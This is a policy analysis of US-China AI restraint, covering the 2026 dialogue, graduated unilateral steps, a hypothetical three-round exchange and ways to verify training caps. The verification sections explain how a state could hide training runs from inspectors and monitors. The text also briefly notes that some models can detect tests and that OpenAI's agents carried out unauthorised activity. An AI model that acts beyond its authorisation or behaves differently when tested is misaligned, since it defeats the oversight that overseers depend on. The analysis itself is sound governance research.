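In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI more broadly during trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify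 using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Neither is a form of restraint, but a channel could help prevent the kind of mistake that sent the two tit-for-tat players into a cycle of punishment. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. The danger is real, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A prompt warning would give officials in Beijing another explanation before they responded, although they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

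The White House set limits on the dialogue from the beginning. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

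The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. Around 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. He described the incident channel as still being set up. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would forbid a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second might allow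 it once a commander had approved the operation.

Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a third version, reporting that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks contained the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The dispute over "central storage" after 1991 arose because two governments used the same phrase for different things. The US and China do not share a phrase, so neither could easily accuse the other of a violation.

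Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety but gave no details of the guardrails.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between these restrictions and the understanding on military AI, which he said had nothing to do with competition. He said that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The US government was therefore willing to discuss how each side uses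 AI, but not to slow its own development or make it easier for China to catch up.

Trump took a similar position at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, saying that the technology needed watching but opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Neither government seems to have published a separate account of the November exchange or said whether the incident channel is working.

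## Which AI activities could be restrained step by step

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in American AI development "because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). His objection is strongest against a pause that covers everything at once. Osgood's strategy starts with a step so small that a government would lose little if its rival did not reciprocate. Some AI activities suit such steps much better than others.

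### Five tests for a step

The nuclear cases suggest five tests.

1. The rival can see it. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm its training pauses in 2026, so no rival could have matched them with confidence.
2. It costs something. Gorbachev's test halt impressed Washington less because officials thought he had just finished his tests.
3. The side that takes it can undo it if no answer comes. This makes a government more willing to start, though it also makes the step less convincing.
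4. It does not expose the side that takes it. If the rival races on, the first mover can still recover.
5. The other side has something comparable to offer. In 1991 both superpowers had old artillery shells to scrap.

The second test is harder to pass with AI than it was with nuclear tests. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that if a country may soon have AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, an aggressive government would gain more from keeping those rivals calm than a peaceful one would. Suppose that calm is worth 20 to a peaceful government and 100 to an aggressive one, which also gets the chance to dominate. Both would give up 10 up front to look harmless, but only the aggressive one would give up 50, so a large sacrifice would suggest aggression. A penalty imposed only if the government breaks its promise would work better, but it would have to exceed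 80, the extra value of the chance to dominate. The problem is smaller for early steps, because a delay of a few months does not bring dominance within reach.

The fourth test depends on how fast the rival could catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that stops while a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower needs 12 months to catch up. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, a source that runs out as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan took several inputs from a scenario written by forecasters, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate China's position.

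*America First* raises the similar idea that slowing American models alone might also slow Chinese ones, since Chinese companies learn a lot from them. This is true in Gan's model, but the follower still catches up within a year. The margin also shrinks during a joint pause if both countries keep adding chips. After two years, a follower that cheated would need less than six months to reach the level at which the frontier was paused. This favours steps that last a few months over ones that last a few years.

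### How the candidates score

The table applies the tests to seven possible steps. The answers are rough judgments based on the assumption that neither side admits inspectors. A model's weights are the internal numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Step | Can the rival see it? | Does it cost something? | Can it be undone? | Is it safe to take alone? | Can the other side match it? |
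|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training runs above a set amount of compute | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Less use of AI agents in AI research | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| No internal use of a model before it passes tests | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No public release of the most capable weights | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| No new large data centres | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
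| No cyber operations against the rival's civilian infrastructure | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Looser chip export rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

A step with a "No" in any column probably can't go first, though it could come later. The first two steps would slow AI progress most directly, but a rival could not see whether either had been taken.

A limit on training compute is easy to state, but it would weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, one year after a cap of 10^26 FLOP took effect, a developer could stay under it and train a model that would originally have needed between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The two governments would therefore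 have to keep lowering the cap. It also has to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a country cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a finished one.

The case for limiting AI agents in research depends on how much they speed it up, which is disputed. The more they speed it up, the more a company would achieve by giving them up, but the faster it would fall behind if it did so alone.

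Testing models before internal use meets every criterion except visibility, and outside evaluators like those Anthropic has let in could partly fix that. Testing would delay a company by weeks. China may also find it easy to match, because its regulators already require registration and testing (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Everyone can see whether a company has published its weights. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. The weights of the largest open models fit on an ordinary portable drive, at about one terabyte, and a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. A company that withholds its weights, by contrast, can still publish them at any time. But the leading Chinese companies publish most of their models, while the leading American ones mostly sell access and keep the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander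 (2026) warn in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Beijing would see pressure on open models as a backdoor attempt to make China less competitive. Washington would have to offer something else comparable, such as a delay in releasing American closed models.

New data centres are easy to observe, but limits on building them would be hard to balance between the US and China. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba planned to invest over 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend 650 billion in 2026 alone. A freeze would halt far more American investment but also preserve the American lead, so each government would have a reason to refuse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* disputes that a freeze is desirable, arguing that countries which coordinate should keep adding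 compute but prepare in advance for the deal to break down. One suggestion, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is to give each side a switch that disables the other's newest chips.

Both governments carry out cyber operations, so both have something to give up. A country notices some attacks on its power grid or hospitals, but it may not know who was responsible, and a month without detected attacks does not prove restraint. Companies may also take part in these operations. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive operations. If that is right, Beijing would want a pledge to cover contractors too.

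Loosening chip export rules would be the hardest step for Washington. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them are the most significant factor in the AI gap that the United States can control (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic also argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Washington could tighten the rules again, but it could not recall chips already sold. Looser rules would also make other American restraint riskier, because in Gan's model a leader that pauses has less time when the follower's own research is faster.

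China's nearest equivalent is its export controls on critical minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States would expire in late November. Looser chip rules might also be worth less to Beijing than Washington assumes. In the CNBC interview that The Straits Times covered, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence.

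### Who can make each move

Few companies are involved. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as responsible for most frontier training runs, and lists Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as comparable Chinese companies.

The American government has already restrained AI companies, but only in how they give others access to their models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew the publicly available one. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5. It also got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls this a "de-facto licensing regime".

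None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model, and it is unclear whether existing law would let a president do that. An executive order in early June set up a voluntary framework for the companies to work with the government, which the administration has kept secret. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) discusses a bipartisan draft bill and a proposal from OpenAI for federal rules, both from the same week. A president could therefore change chip rules and restrain government hackers on his own authority, and could probably delay some releases. He would need the companies' agreement or an act of Congress to cap training or limit research agents.

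Beijing has more direct means. Its regulators can hold up a model that has not passed their tests, and the Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party believes it has its own laboratories under control. But the early Chinese rules dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online, so they may be better suited to controlling what a company offers the public than what it trains in private. Beijing's promises might also be harder to check from outside. American state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and others are suing to make the secret framework public. A Chinese company that quietly broke a limit would probably face fewer such investigations and lawsuits.

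Chinese observers may also be suspicious of a company that holds back on its own, attributing its restraint to commercial motives while treating its progress as part of American state power. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated Google's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. When Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier. A matching statement from the White House would make the suspicion of commercial motives harder to sustain.

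### A waiting period after a threshold

Several published proposals would restrain AI before or without a full treaty. China Books Review's *Before parity*, written before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, responds to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Under this proposal, a country would observe a "defensive catch-up period" when one of its developers' new models crossed a defined capability threshold. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

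The reasoning is that the American lead is temporary, so while it is ahead Washington should set a norm that it will want China to follow later. Meanwhile, engineers would get time to repair flaws that a new model could exploit. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to check the software of selected Chinese firms.

This does well on most of the tests, since a release date is public and a delay is easy to end. Its weakness is that the United States would start waiting at once, while China would only promise to wait later, and a promise that has not yet required any sacrifice is poor evidence. The suggested incentive, Chinese access to such models, would also be hard to get accepted in the United States, where an analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander calls it "politically radioactive". MacCarthy and Schonander also doubt that a credible conversation about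 control is possible until Beijing has comparable models.

### Reassuring a rival who might strike first

Patell and Guest are concerned with a different danger. If Beijing or Moscow believed that American AI would soon make their countries defenceless, they might attack before that happened, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest doubt that AI would give such an advantage, but the fear alone could prompt an attack. They want the United States to show that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if it could.

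This kind of restraint limits how AI is used, without requiring anyone to slow down. One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how models should behave. Another is for the United States to place assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke its word. This resembles the penalty in the earlier example.

They admit that no such measure would fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American superiority and American hostility. Their case depends on the rival being unsure. If Beijing only half believes that dominance is possible, modestly reducing its fears might prevent an attack. The argument seems right, but it implies that the pledge is hardest to believe when the danger is greatest. Governments also change, and a rival may expect power to change the people who hold it. Osgood wanted every programme to begin with a general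 statement of intent, and the pledge could serve as that statement.

### Treaties that wait for a danger point

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post in 2025 proposed a treaty that would limit AI development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of government AI safety institutes, expanded to include China, would decide which models were safe. The proposal is attractive because neither country would give up anything until the danger was real, and because people who disagree about when that will happen could sign the same text.

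The article cited the companies' own if-then commitments as a model. They are now a weaker precedent, because Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause alone. A government may give up nothing when it makes such a commitment, but the commitment may be hardest to keep at the threshold, because a model that crosses it is also the most valuable one yet. Barnett adds that it may be impossible to know when the world has passed a point of no return, and recommends that governments prepare early. Preparations such as tracking chips could begin before the limits apply.

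Other proposals would impose limits immediately. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and stop dangerous research, while people keep using today's safe models. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the July 2026 version, they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

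The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommend but do not predict. According to an *Executive summary* of the plan, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and then the world pauses new training runs while negotiators work out shared rules. When training resumes, companies must publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains that the two countries would then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and stop for several years once models match the best human experts. The plan lets the ceiling rise because the planners expect that a deal forbidding progress for decades would collapse.

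*AI 2040* argues that China would agree to a deal because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but Washington is most likely to refuse exactly those terms. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Graduated steps postpone this conflict without removing it, because the first steps can be too small to change who is ahead.

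MacCarthy and Schonander reject any bargaining for now. They want each country to share its testing methods and adopt safeguards for its own reasons, as Biden and Xi did when they both affirmed human control of nuclear weapons. This would avoid much suspicion. But if neither side's restraint depends on the other's, neither can use its own to get more from the other. The Institute for Progress is more ambitious and wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

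### Three rounds between Washington and Beijing

The following exchange, including its numbers, is hypothetical. Neither government has proposed it. Before the first round, Washington tells Beijing privately what it intends, then announces the whole policy publicly.

| Round | Washington's step | Beijing's reply | Evidence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (months 1–4) | Has American companies wait 45 days before releasing any model above a published level of hacking ability | Has Chinese companies wait 45 days before publishing the weights of any model above the same level | Release dates and public tests of the released models | Washington repeats the step once, then lets it lapse |
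| 2 (months 5–9) | Gets companies to test new models before using them in their own research, and invites Chinese experts to watch one test | Requires the same of Chinese companies and invites American experts | Evaluators' reports and the visits | The visits stop, and the companies go on testing for their own sake |
| 3 (months 10–15) | Agrees a six-month cap on training runs with its companies and holds off new chip restrictions | Adopts the same cap and keeps selling critical minerals | Published lists of large data centres, which each side compares with satellite images | The cap expires, or either side ends it with 14 days' notice |

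The first round uses powers Washington has already shown it has. It would also meet a condition that Beijing seems to have set. In a post in late summer 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress interprets the post as a signal of China's terms. Beijing's reply would hurt Chinese companies more than a delay to closed models would, because they win users abroad by publishing weights. If Beijing does nothing, American companies will have lost some weeks of sales on a few models.

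The second round requires both sides to give up some secrecy and time, so the organisers would have to choose a test that reveals little about how to build the model. The US government already expects the two countries to compare testing methods in their dialogue, and the visits would make that exchange a little more concrete.

The third round is much riskier. It has the highest stakes but the weakest evidence, because a list of data centres does not show what the chips are computing. MacCarthy and Schonander would also object to mixing chips and minerals with safety. Washington could leave chips and minerals out, but Beijing would then have less reason to accept a cap that kept it in second place.

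An end date limits the damage if the cap fails. Both governments already use end dates in trade. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods by only two months. That suspension is part of a negotiated truce, but a government could also put an expiry date on a unilateral measure.

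On Gan's baseline figures, a six-month cap would leave the United States ahead even if China ignored it from the first day. If China had as much computing power as the United States, it would catch up before the cap expired. Washington could not learn from two successful rounds which of these was closer to the truth, and it would learn little about whether Beijing would keep to a limit that mattered more. It would need its own estimate of its lead before it offered the third round.

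## How each side would detect cheating on AI

A six-month cap on training runs would mean little if either side could break it in secret. Each side can look for the other's chips and the electricity and cooling equipment they need, but new algorithms and training data are much harder to spot. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's scientific advisers, gives this difference as one of the main reasons for basing checks on compute.

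### The trace of a training run

The compute in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the time they run. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from one another, so assume they average 30 percent of their top speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they do:

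10,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. With ten times as many chips, the developer could do 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates from Nvidia's specifications that 100,000 would draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. The table gives both figures, and its last column combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of cooling equipment with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

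| H100 chips | Power | Compute in 90 days at 30 percent use | What the site looks like from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 to 0.13 MW | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1.3 MW | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | A building with the kind of cooling units that hospitals and supermarkets have |
| 10,000 | 10 to 13 MW | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling towers |
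| 100,000 | 100 to 130 MW | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Very large halls, rows of backup generators and often a substation |

Frontier developers are at the bottom of this table or beyond it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND working paper, 2025) that frontier projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it from data centre buildings. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Google Omaha* that one Google data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW. At 30 percent use, it could do about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

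The power use that could reveal an AI run is falling as chips improve. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have the computing power of 904,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2028 and to run them on 395 MW. The power needed for each unit of computing would fall by almost two-thirds, so a run that would take about 119 MW there today would take about 44 MW.

A cheat can also use fewer chips for longer, but 10,000 chips would take two and a half years to do what 100,000 can do in 90 days, and the finished model would probably be out of date. During a six-month cap, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform at most about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

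### What a state can see for itself

A state can look for large data centres in satellite images without asking anyone's permission. According to the FAS study, images with 50-centimetre pixels are sharp enough to identify cooling towers by their big round fans and backup generators by their regular rows. A building of similar size with trucks at its loading bays and no such equipment is probably a warehouse. The study compared images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with what the companies had announced, and found discrepancies. A government could check a rival's published list of data centres in the same way.

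Satellites are also good at spotting construction. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the largest American sites take between just over a year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Neither side could therefore start building a huge data centre after a six-month cap began and use it before the cap expired, so the danger during a short cap comes from chips that are already installed.

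Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. The FAS study accepts that satellites cannot see indoors, but maintains that their images are useful for rough estimates of capacity. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it. A company could therefore break a cap undetected in a known data centre.

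Hidden data centres become much harder to recognise below about 10 MW. Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the difference to cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have one. A cooling tower next to a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore suspicious, but a 1 MW site uses air-cooled units like those on many hotels and offices.

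Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from a single test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the test assumed that nobody was trying to hide the building. If a government disguised its site, Koopmanschap and Barten think a rival could not rule out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. The rival would also have to find the site, which is difficult in a large country. Epoch AI says it may miss sites below 100 MW because no news report or database points to them.

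Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws a steady load day and night. But so do refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. To get the records, a foreign government would also need the electricity company's help, or spies inside it. A site with its own generators might not appear in the records at all, though satellite images may show the generators. When xAI installed gas turbines across the state border from its second Memphis site, researchers found them in public satellite images, according to TechSpot.

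Chip sales give a better idea of the total. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

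If a million chips were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could do 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, five times as much as the Omaha site. They are almost certainly scattered among many owners, so this figure is only an upper limit on what a cheater could have. But it means that tracing 95 percent of the world's chips would still not rule out a secret frontier model.

Each side could also detect cheating by tracking AI researchers. GPT-4's published list of contributors has 287 names and Google's Gemini list has 1,254, so a rival might notice if a few hundred well-known researchers suddenly disappeared from conferences and job sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for frontier work. Intelligence agencies already follow communities of this size, and can also look for payments for rented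 chips or new staff.

A rival can test published models too. If a Chinese model were much better than its declared compute could explain, Washington would have reason to ask questions. But researchers cannot accurately predict a model's capability from its compute, and some models can detect tests. This check would also miss models that a company keeps for internal use.

Spies and intercepted messages may be the only way to find a well-hidden project. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But a government usually cannot publish such evidence without exposing its source, so Washington might be certain that Beijing had cheated and still be unable to convince other countries.

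### What a side can show without a treaty

A side that is keeping its word can make it easier for its rival to check. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a UNIDIR study, sets out what demonstrative verification needs to be convincing: a detailed published protocol, open data instead of intelligence estimates, and possibly independent observers. The study covers nuclear weapons and space, but its advice also applies to AI. A protocol for a training cap would name the data centres it covers, define a training run, list the records the state will release and say who may visit.

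Publishing the protocol first also makes it harder for a host to be selective later, as the Soviet hosts were with the seismometers in Kazakhstan. If the Chinese government promised monthly visits to 20 named sites and then cancelled visits to two of them, everyone would notice.

The table covers the main kinds of evidence that a government or company could offer.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses | Can anyone use it today? |
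|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they should be | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones compute | In part; researchers have traced most chips to an owner |
| Visits to data centres | How many chips a site has and whether they are on | Undeclared sites, and work done between visits | Yes, if the host agrees |
| Workload records | What the owner says each chip did | False entries, unless someone checks them | The records, yes; secure ways to check them, no |
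| Embedded evaluators | Internal models and what staff are working on | Projects hidden from the evaluators' colleagues | Yes, in a few American companies |
| Meters and network sensors | Whether a site's activity fits its records | Small amounts of forbidden work | Only after more development |
| Chips that report their own use | Which programs the chips ran | Older chips, and chips that someone has tampered with | Some parts exist, but not secure against a state |
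| Protected whistleblowing | Violations that staff know about | Projects with few, loyal staff | Yes |

A chip register is feasible because few companies make the important parts. Koopmanschap and Barten list the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which dominates the packaging of advanced AI chips; three makers of the fast memory those chips use; and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each new chip when it leaves the factory and use cameras to check that it stays where it should. Older chips are a bigger problem, because the register would rely on their owners to declare them.

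Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because engineers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites. If several sites with 5,000 chips each can work together, none of them has to be large enough to attract attention. A register of chips would still show that some were missing, provided it had included them.

Because a register does not show what the chips are doing, inspectors would use compute accounting. The owner would declare every job, and the inspectors would check that the jobs are genuine and account for all the available chip time. At a site with 10,000 chips, the jobs would have to add up to 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. The inspectors could pick jobs at random and rerun parts of them on separate computers. If 5 percent of the declared jobs were false, rerunning 50 would give a 92 percent chance of finding at least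 one false job.

The owner could also leave a job off the list, which is harder to catch because inspectors can only estimate how much work the chips could have done. If their estimate is accurate to within 5 percent, the owner could hide up to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP at a site with 10,000 chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, the owner could hide up to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The same percentage error therefore matters far more for the companies with the most chips.

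Neither government would let the other rerun its training jobs on a foreign computer, so they would need a data centre that both trusted, and none exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes building one and installing simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. It concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are also optimistic that verification is feasible, but they say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first.

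Until better verification technology exists, governments could compensate by allowing inspectors more access. One method particularly suited to a training cap is to connect chips in groups of 128 and slow the links between groups. The site could still serve customers but could not carry out a large training run, because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data and answering users' questions does not. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables, but not read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. The method would not stop small runs, since a single group could still do about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days.

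Chips that report their own use would give the most precise evidence. Many already check their basic software for tampering before starting up. But Baker and colleagues warn that a government would have to trust the company that designed the chip, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust Nvidia. Separate devices, such as power meters or sensors on network cables, avoid this problem because both sides can inspect them. They are less precise, and covering every AI chip could take millions of them.

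Evidence may be easier to get from people than from hardware. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had inspectors living near every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests offering asylum to AI whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing would probably work better against American companies than Chinese ones, since an American engineer can more easily find a lawyer or journalist. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that talking to an inspector does not in itself look disloyal.

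Embedded evaluators see more than visitors do, but those now working in American companies report to the public and the companies, and Beijing has no say in choosing them. An evaluator from a neutral country might be more credible to both governments. Baker and colleagues add that third parties take longer to set up and lack a major power's intelligence services.

### How several weak methods combine

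Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: features built into chips, network sensors, power meters and similar devices, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Each is fallible, but a side that cheats has to get past all of them.

Suppose three methods have a 10, 15 and 20 percent chance of catching a violation in any month. These percentages are invented, because there is no record of states catching or missing secret training runs. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the violation in a month is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 0.61, so the chance that at least one catches it is 39 percent. Over four months, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.61 to the fourth power, or about 0.14, so the chance of detection rises to 86 percent.

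It is generous to assume that the three methods are independent, because all of them might depend on the same informant or miss the same disguised building. A side that cheated would also look for the place with the fewest checks, so its chance of being caught would be the chance at that weakest point, as Baker and colleagues point out. The table shows how much this matters.

| Situation | Chance of detection in one month | Chance over four months |
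|---|---|---|
| Three independent methods all cover the violation | 39 percent | 86 percent |
| The weaker methods catch only what the strongest also catches | 20 percent | 59 percent |
| The violation is at a hidden site that only the weakest method covers | 10 percent | 34 percent |

In the last situation, more meters and inspectors at known data centres would not raise the 34 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that most of the attention went to monitoring facilities that inspectors already know about. Such monitoring is still useful because it leaves a cheat with only the hidden sites, which are smaller and more expensive to run. But the chance of finding those sites limits how much confidence the whole system can give.

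Small violations in several places can also add up. A government might run part of a forbidden project in the unexplained time at a declared site and the rest at an undeclared one, keeping each part too small for inspectors to notice.

### False alarms

Every method will sometimes produce false alarms. If each of the three independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any month, an honest rival has a 14 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm each month and an 84 percent chance over a year. If the other side resumed training after every alarm, the restraint would probably collapse within a year even if nobody cheated.

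A government could wait to act until two methods raise an alarm in the same month. This would cut the chance of a false accusation over a year to about 8 percent, but it would also cut the chance of catching a real violation from 39 to 6 percent a month, and from 86 to 22 percent over four months.

At the first sign of cheating, it would make more sense to ask the rival for an explanation and retaliate only if it refuses to answer. Washington and Beijing could use their incident channel for such questions. A visit could settle many of them, and the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent by allowing inspections of any site at short notice with no right of refusal. No country has ever requested one. Asking for a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, so a rival might find it easier to accept a fixed number of visits each year without justification.

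False alarms also increase with the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Suppose an analyst examines 1,000 large sites, one of which hides a forbidden project, with a method that detects that site 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The method will wrongly flag about 20 sites, so a flagged site has only about a 4 percent chance of hiding the project. The same study estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. With 20,000 sites, there would be about 400 false alarms, and the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent.

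American negotiators had the same trouble in 1959 with earthquakes that looked like underground nuclear tests, and proposed to inspect a sample of the suspicious tremors. Sampling would be easier with data centres, because they stay in place and analysts can check them again with a different method. Analysts might suspect a site because of its cooling, for example, then rule it out after checking its electricity bills or owner.

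### What the checks give away

Inspectors who can tell whether a company is training a model can often learn how it does so. Algorithms are especially vulnerable, since an inspector may be able to memorize a method that would take months of research to find. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the information that leaves the site. Inspectors could work there and report only whether it complies, or a program could do the analysis and then have its memory erased. Both sides would have to trust the program, and each would suspect the other of having found a way to fool it.

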